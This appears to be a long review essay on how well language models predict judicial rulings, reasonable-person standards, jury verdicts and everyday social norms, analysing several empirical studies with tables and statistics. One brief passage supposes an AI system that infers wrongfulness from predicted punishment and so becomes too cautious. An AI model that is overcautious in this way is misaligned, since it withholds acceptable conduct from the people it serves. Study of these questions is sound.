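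Judges also have ways to soften the law without ignoring it. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), a response to the experiment, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may warn the lawyers beforehand that settling would be wise, rule from the bench instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. She also has a limited power to do what is fair between the parties. An experiment that records only who won, or a model that learned from published opinions, would miss most of this.

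GPT-4o's strong response to precedent may not support the claim that the models are more faithful to the law than judges are. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak, and a good judge may give a weak precedent little weight. GPT-4o could therefore have made a legal mistake, like a student who has learned to find the closest case and follow it. The car accident scenario supports the claim better, at least for judges in Wyoming, who had a clear rule and didn't follow it as reliably as the models did.

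So the answer seems to differ between rules and standards. Under a clear rule, the strongest models tested apply the law at least as well as federal judges do, and judges' departures from it are hard to justify as discretion. Under a standard, the models' regularity is not obviously a virtue, because the law has deliberately left the decision to someone's judgment. The car accident experiment did vary facts that its standard makes relevant, namely where the accident happened and where the people lived, but only by swapping two states. A better test of discretion would vary something that comes in degrees, such as how thick the fog was, and check whether models and judges respond to it in the same way. (Whether models can match ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable is a separate matter.)

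*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises an objection that would remain however well models scored on tests. It argues that producing plausible legal text isn't enough to count as legitimate interpretation, and that supporters of using language models to interpret law haven't explained what else is required. A judge's ruling binds the parties even if a model would have reasoned better. This is a strong objection to replacing judges, but a weaker one to an AI system that interprets the law only to guide its own conduct, as any citizen must, and accepts the court's decision as final.

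For prediction, it doesn't matter which reading is right. If judges respond to things they never write down, a model that learns law from opinions will learn what Posner calls the "official story" and predict that judges do what they say they do. A model trained on votes can learn more, and Stiglitz's Supreme Court model was trained on each justice's past votes. But such a model can learn about an influence that opinions omit only if the case record includes it, and a judge's impression of a defendant is often not recorded.

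Models diverge when the law leaves a choice open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice about whether to break a contract. In each case, the person had received a better offer and could fully compensate the other side. American contract law mostly settles what the person would owe and leaves the choice to her. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both systems could know the law of damages perfectly and still give a client opposite advice, so the advice depends largely on which system is used.

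## Can models predict what ordinary people find reasonable?

Some legal standards depend directly on what ordinary people would do or think. The best known is the reasonable person standard in accident law. Someone who injures another person is negligent, and usually has to pay, if she took less care than a reasonable person would have in her place. An English court introduced the test in 1837, when it asked what "a man of ordinary prudence" would have done. Contract law, consumer protection and the law of policing use similar tests. In the United States, juries often apply them, so predicting a verdict requires predicting what ordinary people find reasonable.

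Legal scholars dispute whether the standard describes people or prescribes to them. On the descriptive view, a reasonable person takes the precautions that people in her community normally take. On the prescriptive view, she takes the ones they ought to take. The American judge Learned Hand held the second view. He wrote in 1932 that some precautions are so necessary that skipping them is negligent even if everybody skips them, and a later opinion of his gave the formula that law students still learn. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution for which

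$$B<PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the chance of an accident without it, and $L$ the loss that the accident would cause. By this test, someone who won't spend $50 to remove a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage is negligent, because the expected loss is $200.

Many scholars think the standard does some of both, and ordinary usage seems to support this view. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) describes a 2018 survey in which the legal philosopher Kevin Tobia asked over 200 people about quantities such as the number of weeks a building project runs late. The amount people called reasonable tended to fall between the amount they thought average and the amount they thought ideal.

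The dispute matters because an accurate prediction of public opinion would nearly answer the legal question under a purely descriptive standard, but would be evidence at most under a prescriptive one. The public can be wrong about what care requires.

### Treating model sessions as experimental subjects

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether language models' judgments of what is reasonable match those of ordinary people. Asking the models directly would not have worked well. Their training data includes legal textbooks and famous cases, so a correct answer may only reflect memorized law. They also tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want.

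Arbel's method copies the randomised experiments that psychologists run on people. He starts from a published experiment in which participants read different versions of a story. A program then sends the story to a model in thousands of separate sessions. The model has no memory of other sessions, so Arbel treats each session as a separate participant. In one of his experiments, each simulated participant reads one randomly chosen version. In another, each simulated participant judges every version, with a new session for each, so the model cannot compare the versions and make its answers look consistent.

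In most of the comparisons, the model also answers as a particular person. One set of instructions describes Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democratic, and specifies her income, religion and temperament. Arbel ran every experiment with and without such personas.

Finally, he compares the differences between versions instead of the raw scores. Suppose that a model's score is always $a+k$ times the score a person would give. If changing the story raises people's scores by $\Delta$, it raises the model's by

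$$k\Delta.$$

The constant $a$ has disappeared, so it doesn't matter if the model is harsher than people by the same amount in every case. But $k$ remains, so a model that exaggerates will still show differences that are too large. Arbel counts a replication as successful if the model's scores move in the same direction as people's.

### Common precautions and cheap ones

Arbel's first experiment repeats a 2021 study by the law professor Christopher Jaeger, in which 99 people judged whether someone who had caused an accident was negligent. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution that would have prevented the accident, and whether that precaution was cheap or expensive. He combined each person's verdict and confidence into a score on a 21-point scale. Arbel gave the same scenarios to seven models, each playing 99 personas.

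| Change in the story | Rise in negligence score, people | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution cheap instead of expensive | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.41 | 6.75 |

People cared much more about what others do than about cost, and chance could easily explain the small effect of cost. When the models played personas, six of the seven also gave more weight to what others do, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. By contrast, Hand's formula and the textbooks that teach it put cost first. The models' ordering was less clear without personas, when the effect of what others do was only about a quarter larger than the effect of cost.

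The experiment does not support using the models to estimate how large an effect is. When given personas, they overstated the effect of commonness about twofold and the effect of cost fourfold. Mistral Medium came closest to people, with effects of 7.42 for commonness and 1.69 for cost.

If the true human effect of cost is 1.11 points, a uniform exaggeration would not produce these numbers, since doubling 1.11 gives only about 2.2. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter, or that people may care about cost more than Jaeger's small study could detect. The second explanation would fit a uniform exaggeration if the true human effect were about 2.3 points, which is possible but near the top of the study's 95% range of −0.35 to 2.56. Arbel proposes repeating the study with more people, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

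Arbel collected over 5,500 responses, but they come from seven models reading variations on four accident stories, so the models' averages are less secure than they look. Collecting more responses would measure those models' reactions to those stories more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the order holds for a fifth story.

### Lies and hidden fees

The second experiment repeats a 2020 study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. In the scenario, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, saying a camera is a bicycle. In the other, the clerk tells the truth about the item but lies about the points. Participants rated how much the customer had consented to the purchase and how much the lie mattered to him.

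| Rating from 1 to 7 | People, lie about the item | People, lie about the points | Models, lie about the item | Models, lie about the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered | 5.46 | 6.31 | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far he consented | 3.68 | 4.72 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, yet they also thought the customer had consented more when he heard that lie. The models' average ratings show the same odd pattern, and seven of the eight models reproduced each part of it.

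This is a success by Arbel's criterion, but the models were wrong about whether people would say the customer had consented, which matters more in practice. When the clerk lied about the points, people's average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards saying that the customer had consented. The models' average was 2.42, a fairly clear no. An AI system relying on the models would have wrongly predicted that people would not accept the sale as consensual, even though the models correctly predicted which lie people think is worse for consent.

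The models could have learned this pattern from legal writing. A standard summary of American accident law says that consent is ineffective if it results from a lie about the essential character of the conduct. That summary, which Arbel cites in his own notes, weakens his argument that the models must have learned the pattern from ordinary people. His reason is that legal doctrine treats lies about what matters to the buyer as especially damaging to consent.

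The third experiment uses a study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about a consumer who is told that a service has no fee, then discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment that only the fine print mentions. They had put the same questions to laypeople and to people trained at elite law schools, so Arbel could check which group the models resembled. All eight models gave their highest rating to whether a court would enforce the fee, their next highest to whether the consumer had consented to it, and their lowest to whether it was fair. Both laypeople and the legally trained group gave the same order, so it doesn't show which group the models resembled more. The ratings themselves were closer to the laypeople's for five models and to the legally trained group's for three, a split that Arbel acknowledges could easily be chance. Personas moved the models' ratings about 0.3 points closer to the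 laypeople's on each question.

### Asking for the number itself

Patel and colleagues asked directly for raw scores, which Arbel mostly avoids. They put 25 short questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, to 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025. About half of the people named the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest named the amount they thought ideal. The researchers asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times.

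Patel and colleagues detected no difference between models and people on two of the questions, one about construction delays and one about how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports him. On 19 of the 25, the models' answers were systematically higher or lower. With about 500 model answers per question, a statistical test can detect quite small differences, so the size of a difference matters more than whether it was detected. To measure size, they calculated the chance that a random model's answer would exceed a random person's, counting ties as half. A chance of 50% means that neither group tends to give higher answers, and the chance was above 80% or below 20% on only four questions. They conclude that models generally track human judgments of reasonableness.

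Some of the exceptions are serious. The models tended to favour the government and companies, as these median answers show:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
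| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The nine-fold gap on detention is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that no model median was "wildly divergent" from the human one. The models may have been recalling the 90 days that US immigration law generally gives the authorities to carry out a removal order, rather than favoring the government. Almost all of them also answered 24 hours for a landlord's notice, the period that several US states require by statute. The instructions might have encouraged such recall by asking everyone to imagine making the judgments in a legal setting.

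If that is the explanation, it conflicts with Arbel's conclusion that models reason more like the public than like lawyers. Personas may account for some of the disagreement, because Patel and colleagues didn't use them and Arbel found they brought the models closer to laypeople. The two studies also differ on whom the models favour. Arbel's models were harder on dishonest sellers than the public was, giving lower ratings for the customer's consent and the fairness of the hidden fee, while Patel and colleagues' models were easier on companies. A user therefore can't correct the answers by adjusting them all in one direction.

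The models also agreed with each other more than people did on many questions. On what a city may charge for a demonstration permit, at least half of the model answers were exactly $50, while the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. Agreement among models is therefore a misleading measure of how certain a jury's verdict is. One exception was immigrant detention, where the models varied more than people did.

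The evidence that the models' answers match some groups' better than others' is weaker. Patel and colleagues compared patterns of answers across all 25 questions and found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates. But the similarity scores barely differ. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The differences are statistically significant mainly because the researchers drew thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same few hundred people. The men and women in the survey gave detectably different answers to only two of the questions.

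### Models in the jury box

Jurors have to judge a whole case, with conflicting evidence and a defendant who may speak. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Several of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are newer than those in the other two studies. The statement left the verdict unchanged roughly 70% to 80% of the time. On average, it made verdicts more severe for 15 models and less severe for the other five.

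Wu notes that jury researchers have also found that most jurors make up their minds early and that emotional appeals can backfire. The resemblance is loose, because no human jurors decided these cases. Whether speaking helped the defendant also depended on the model, so at least some of the models must predict real jurors' reactions poorly.

On October 24, 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina. The defendant was Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old accused of helping with a robbery at his school. According to UNC School of Law, law students argued the case live while the models received the testimony as text. After several rounds of deliberation, all three models voted to acquit because the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intent. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise, based it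 on a real case in which he had defended the accused. The judge in that case convicted the defendant, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

The contrast between the two verdicts doesn't measure how well the models predict a jury's decision, because the verdicts rested on different evidence and the real case had no jury. The organisers meant to provoke discussion, and they did. SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Thursday, October 30* quotes Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel afterwards, who felt that the models might have been discussing "whether or not to order coffee or tea". Jain also pointed out that a human jury may refuse to convict someone who is plainly guilty if it thinks the prosecution unjust. She doubts that AI systems would ever ask why a case was a criminal matter.

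### A dictionary for judges?

Arbel proposes that judges consult models to learn what ordinary people think, much as they consult dictionaries to check what words mean. His main example is a 1999 case about a television advertisement that offered a fighter jet for seven million Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the offer seriously, but she had no way to check how the teenagers who watched the advertisement understood it. Arbel argues that a judge with a model to consult could still depart from public opinion, but would have to defend that as a choice rather than present it as a fact about people.

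Arbel sensibly limits the models to advising courts. They would be most useful where the legal question is about what people think, such as whether a label misleads consumers, and least useful where the law deliberately sets its own standard. A court would have to disclose which model and instructions it used, so that both sides could challenge them. Arbel also warns that models favour majority views and that their knowledge of public attitudes goes out of date.

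Judges would often need the kind of answer that Arbel's experiments show models give badly. He says that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than at estimating how much it matters. Yet he imagines a judge writing that, according to GPT-4, 68% of teenagers would see the advertisement as an offer. Nothing in the three experiments suggests that such a percentage would be accurate. The results also varied by model. Mistral Medium was the closest to people on negligence, but Grok-4-Fast was the closest on consent, and on the hidden fee Mistral Medium's answers were closer to the lawyers' than to the public's.

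Even the successes may be partly due to contamination, because the three original studies appeared in law reviews in 2020 and 2021, well before the models were released. Separate sessions keep a model's answers from influencing each other, but they don't remove the influence of articles in its training data. Arbel concedes that he can't completely rule out such leakage. Most of the models missed the studies' numbers by a wide margin, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the articles. But a model that had picked up only the main findings would get the directions of the effects right and their sizes wrong, which is what Arbel found.

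The other survey allows a rough check for contamination, because 13 of its 25 questions come from Tobia's published study and 12 are new. The models' answers tended to differ from people's on 8 of the 13 old questions and 11 of the 12 new ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but a gap of this size could be chance, and the new questions include more about police and immigration. Two of the four largest differences are on old questions and two are on new ones.

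A much better test would collect people's answers to new stories and keep them unpublished until the models had answered too. Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a questionnaire that took under seven minutes, which comes to about $700 in wages. Government surveys are more expensive. Arbel cites an estimate that each one costs the US government $65,000, and federal agencies need approval before they question ten or more people. But at the price Patel and colleagues paid, researchers can easily afford to check models against the public, and for many questions a regulator or lawyer might put to a model, asking people directly would also be affordable.

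## How closely do models match a community's average judgment of what is appropriate?

Most questions about how to behave never reach a court or jury. Informal norms settle whether someone may sing on a bus or read in church. Researchers can measure such a norm with a consensus rating, the average judgment of a sample of people about one act in one situation. Language models predict these averages well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, found that GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 Americans who produced them. However, they asked the model to estimate the average and asked the people only for their own ratings, which gave the model a large advantage.

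### Whose norms did the early datasets record?

Researchers first collected everyday norms to teach them to models. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), paid online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", about 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, gathered 626,714 existing verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model that answers moral questions about everyday acts and learned from 1.7 million judgments in existing datasets, including Social Chemistry. For *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), paid online workers produced 155,000 norms by starting from an act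 and naming circumstances that would make it expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for the barista on duty.

All of these judgments come from narrow groups. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking North America, the NormBank workers all lived in the United States, and the Scruples verdicts came from people who chose to comment on that forum. Each item also received few judgments. Half of the Scruples anecdotes have eight verdicts or fewer. When outside raters checked a sample of NormBank, a majority judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what the workers knew. One worker marked it as normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. When a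 model's prediction differs from a label like that, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, also objects to it on principle. The paper accepts that a large collection of judgments might help to describe what people believe, but argues that a model that makes its own judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. A description can include conflicting opinions, but a model that has to give one answer must favor some opinions over others. The objection has less force against a model that estimates a consensus rating and presents it as one, because "Americans rate this 2.7 out of 9" doesn't imply that they are right.

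### 555 everyday scenarios

Strimling and colleagues paired each of 37 behaviours, such as arguing, belching, flirting and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and one's own room, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States, balanced by gender, age, education and politics, rated random selections of these scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

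In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give each scenario, to two decimal places. They asked five times and averaged the answers. They then measured each participant's average distance from the group's ratings and did the same for the model. In August they repeated the test with three other models.

| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded to whole numbers |
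|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Participants gave whole numbers, so even someone with perfectly typical opinions would usually miss an average of 6.4 by a little. The rounding makes only a small difference here.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the consensus ratings, meaning that a straight line fitted to a plot of the ratings against the estimates accounts for 89% of the variation between scenarios. GPT-5 explained slightly more, 91%, although its average error was larger, and Claude Sonnet 4 explained the least, 82%. A model can explain more of the variance and still have a larger average error because the line can correct for estimates that are all too high or too spread out. For example, a model that rated every scenario exactly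 one point too high would explain 100% of the variance but have an average error of one point. Average error is the more relevant measure for a system that has to decide whether an act is acceptable.

The 89% also needs a baseline, just as accuracy on court rulings does. Some behaviours, such as fighting, are unwelcome almost anywhere, and some situations, such as being in one's own room, allow almost anything. Predictions based only on how acceptable each behaviour is in general and how strict each situation is could probably explain much of the variance. Strimling and colleagues compare the models with people but not with such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 89% depends on knowing how particular behaviours fit particular situations, for example that reading suits a bus better than a date.

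Contamination seems a minor worry. The scenarios extend a design that two psychologists published in 1974, so a model could have read about the earlier results, but a model that had memorised the new averages would not have made the mistakes described below. The ratings come from one country, which is a more serious limit because models greatly understate how much everyday norms differ between societies (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, 2026).

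### Mistakes the models share

The largest errors were far larger than the average errors. The following table shows some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, with the other models' estimates.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Read in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
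| Read in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Run at a football game | 4.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Strimling and colleagues tentatively suggest that three of the models took reading in church to mean reading a private book during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may show people kissing in cinemas more often than real audiences would find appropriate.

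The first of these explanations makes the models look somewhat better. The scenarios are only a few words long, so part of the task is to guess what the participants imagined. An AI system that could see the hymn book would not have to guess, but a system that plans its actions from short written instructions would face the same problem.

Four of GPT-4.5's 555 errors were larger than 3 points. If its errors followed a normal distribution with the same average size, even one error that large would be unlikely. So the model is usually close but occasionally very wrong. The test doesn't show whether the model could identify which estimates were likely to be wrong, because the instructions were to give only the estimate, with no statement of confidence.

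The models tended to err in the same direction. Strimling and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors across all the scenarios, and found values from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). A little of this correlation comes from chance error in the human averages. If 40 raters happen to be unusually tolerant of whistling, for example, every model will seem too strict about it. But these averages are precise enough that this effect would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

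Shared errors limit what a designer can gain by consulting several models. The approximation used earlier for Supreme Court votes applies here too. With an average correlation of 0.49, four models are worth about

$$\frac{4}{1+3\times 0.49}\approx 1.6$$

independent ones. Averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, whereas averaging four independent models would halve it. Agreement between models is also a poor sign that they are right. All four put mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, at least two points below the consensus rating.

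### Is the model really better than every participant?

A participant who gives her own opinion isn't trying to match the average, and she will usually miss it simply because people differ. Suppose that the ratings of a scenario are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ randomly chosen people will then miss the group's average by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

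A standard deviation of 2 among individual ratings is realistic for this survey. Strimling and colleagues give the median standard error of the consensus ratings, a measure of their sampling noise, as 0.32, which with 40 raters implies a standard deviation of about $0.32\times\sqrt{40}$, or 2. The expected error is then 1.6 points for one person and 0.7 for the average of five. GPT-4.5, with an error of 0.68, is therefore about as accurate as the average of five to six raters, and Claude Sonnet 4 is about as accurate as the average of three to four.

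These figures are calculated as if the consensus ratings were exact. But the ratings come from a sample of only 40 people, so even a perfect predictor of what all Americans think would have shown an error of about 0.26. Correcting for this noise raises GPT-4.5's estimated accuracy to that of roughly six raters averaged together. Its error of 0.68 is good compared with 1.6 for one person's opinion, but it leaves clear room for improvement.

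A model that estimates the average about as well as a panel of five or six people will beat nearly anyone who answers alone, so beating all 555 participants is less surprising. Lourie and colleagues faced the same gap between individuals and groups when they worked out the best possible score on the Reddit anecdotes. Their ideal predictor is based on how the whole community would divide on each story, which they liken to "ensembling infinite humans", so no individual could match it, however well she understood the forum.

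Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ but defend the comparison. They argue that people who rate an act's appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, and to a lesser degree their own preference. On this view, each rating is an estimate of the same thing the model was estimating. They cite psychological research in which people try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgments.

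Participants may sometimes report the social norm rather than their own taste. A man who loves singing on buses may well give it a 2, because he knows how other passengers feel. But the model's prompt, which Strimling and colleagues wrote to match the participants' task, refers to a subjective "impression" or "feeling" about appropriateness, which suggests that participants were asked for their own judgment. Only the model was then told to estimate what other people would answer. Even a participant who reports the norm isn't estimating the average answer. If she thinks that fighting in church is as inappropriate as anything can be, she will answer 0. If the researchers had asked her for the average, she might have said 0.5, because a few people always answer oddly.

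The researchers propose fixing this in future work by asking people to predict the average too. Some people would surely do much better than 1.6. Until someone runs that comparison on these scenarios, the evidence supports the claim that the models estimate American consensus ratings about as well as a small panel would, but not that they understand the norms better than the people who live by them.

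An estimate as accurate as a small panel's is still useful. Someone who asked five neighbours before doing anything doubtful would be unusually careful, and a model can produce an estimate of similar quality in seconds for any act that can be described in a sentence. However, a panel's error shrinks as more neighbours join, while asking the model again does little to correct a mistaken belief, such as that reading in church is rude. The model estimates in Strimling and colleagues' study were already averages of five answers per scenario.

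The remaining error does more harm when an act's rating is close to the system's cutoff for avoiding it. Suppose a system avoids anything it expects people to rate below 4.5, the middle of the scale. For an act whose true rating is 5.5, an error as large as GPT-4.5's would put the estimate below the cutoff about one time in eight, but this should almost never happen for an act rated 8.5. The average error across 555 scenarios, many of them easy, is weak evidence of how well a model does on the doubtful ones, where predictions would be most useful.

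### Predicting who will react, and how

Normative competence also includes predicting what a group will punish. A consensus rating isn't enough to predict this, because people may agree that an act is rude and still not punish it.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this second skill on 450 situations adapted from Social Chemistry, most of which the human raters considered inappropriate. Each of the 871 American participants read three situations. They said what an observer would do and should do about the behaviour if the observer was close to the person (family or a good friend), knew them slightly (such as a coworker), or was a stranger. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise the person, or celebrate.

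People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. Direct confrontation made up 35% of the expected responses from family and close friends, 12.5% of those from acquaintances, and 8% of those from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22%, 38% and 60%, respectively. Rai and colleagues think this restraint is itself a norm, because people may think a stranger has no standing to scold someone in the street.

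The test included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models that anyone can download. The models predicted more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The smaller models overestimated gossip the most, by up to 66% for acquaintances. The three large models and one of the small ones shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger, which matched part of the pattern in people's answers. When asked what the observer should do rather than would do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

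Rai and colleagues also reduced the task to a yes-or-no question, whether the observer would punish the person at all. The models did worst when the observer was a stranger. The paper gives two sets of average scores that don't match, but both fall with social distance. Part of the drop may come from the use of F1 scores, which tend to be lower when punishment is rarer. If close observers punished in 78% of cases and strangers in 40%, someone who predicted punishment every time would score 0.88 for close observers and 0.57 for strangers. The use of F1 scores can't explain the bias in the models' more detailed answers, because that bias was measured by comparing how often people and models chose each response.

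Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. When Claude predicted that strangers would condemn an act, it was right 80% of the time, but it identified only 73% of the cases in which they did. Llama 4 Scout, one of the smaller models, identified 96% of those cases, but its predictions of condemnation were right only 69% of the time. The two models' F1 scores were about 0.76 and 0.80. A system relying on Llama's predictions would often avoid acts that nobody would have condemned, while one relying on Claude's would offend people more often.

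This human benchmark is weaker than the one in Strimling and colleagues' study. Some situations had only three raters, who agreed only moderately. The raters also predicted reactions rather than observing them. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others will punish. If these raters did too, the models' predictions are even further from how people would actually react.

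Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot would respond to predicted wrongfulness rather than predicted punishment, so it could overestimate punishment without changing its behaviour, but a system that inferred wrongfulness from the punishment it expected would become too cautious. Rai and colleagues worry more about users. If people ask a chatbot how their friends or neighbours will react and the answer is consistently too harsh, they may come to believe their community is less tolerant than it is. Norms that few people privately support can persist because each person thinks everyone else would enforce them.

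### Why would predicting text teach a model what is appropriate?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that people decide what to do in much the same way as a language model produces text. This would help explain how a network trained to predict the next word can match a community's judgments of what is appropriate without any first-hand experience of social life.

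They call the process predictive pattern completion, in which a person's brain represents the present situation and relevant memories, then generates a likely continuation. Someone who steps into a lift turns to face the doors because that is how the sequence normally continues. She doesn't need to work out whether facing the back wall would have any downside for her.

In the theory, this process produces conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. Some conventions concern how people express approval or disapproval, both of which Leibo and colleagues call sanctioning. When such a convention applies among strangers throughout a large group, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. Norms can therefore be quite arbitrary, since almost any behaviour can become a precedent, and they change when the precedents do. In Hadfield and Weingast's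 model, by contrast, the buyers support a boycott because each has worked out that it serves her interests.

If people complete patterns they learned from precedent, and much precedent is written down, then a network trained to continue that writing learns many of the same patterns. It can learn arbitrary norms as easily as sensible ones. Leibo and colleagues illustrate what has changed since 2016 with another problem from that year's catalogue of AI accidents, which also included the robot and the vase. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Researchers then expected designers to struggle to write a reward function for this. A language model has already learned that people rarely want their wrappers back, so a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

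This theory predicts the accuracy that Strimling and colleagues measured, but so does a simpler explanation. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes the view that a model is a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". Millions of people contributed to its training text, and the more often they endorse a statement there, the more likely the model is to accept it. On this view, the model is close to the average because it has absorbed something like an average, regardless of how people make their own decisions. Leibo and colleagues might not object, since they present their picture of the mind as a useful model rather than a description of what people are really like.

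Both explanations imply that models will make mistakes where writing gives a distorted picture of life, and much of the evidence fits this. People write about the stranger who shouted at a queue-jumper but seldom about the many who said nothing, so a model that learned from their stories would expect too much shouting. Rai and colleagues suggest this as a cause of the harshness they found, but they also suspect the later stages of training, in which developers may reward firm answers and open condemnation of bad behaviour. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because every model they tested had both learned from people's writing and been through the later training.

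For the same reason, Strimling and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning from text alone is enough for a model to judge what is appropriate. Developers also train such models on people's ratings of their answers, which could teach them directly what people find appropriate. Testing a model trained only to predict text would help settle this.

Leibo and colleagues also identify norms that these tests can hardly measure. People know how close to stand to someone they are talking to, but they can't state the rule precisely, and a survey made of short phrases can't describe it precisely either. Among friends, what is appropriate depends on their history together. If two friends take turns paying for dinner, both know whose turn it is, but a model would need to be given that information even if it could predict every norm in the country.

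## Do the predictions hold across cultures, divided opinion and changing norms?

Language models estimate average American ratings of everyday behaviour about as well as a small panel of Americans would. But a single average from one country in one year is easy to predict. An AI system might have to predict the judgment of a society that its training text describes poorly, or of a community whose members disagree or have recently changed their minds. It would also have to predict how people will judge its own actions, although most writing about right and wrong is about human actions.

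### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested four models against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which ran from July 2023 to May 2024. The survey's 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing and arguing, with ten situations. Respondents rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating of every scenario in every society.

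| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Size of estimated differences between societies, relative to the survey | Respondents with a larger error than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% |

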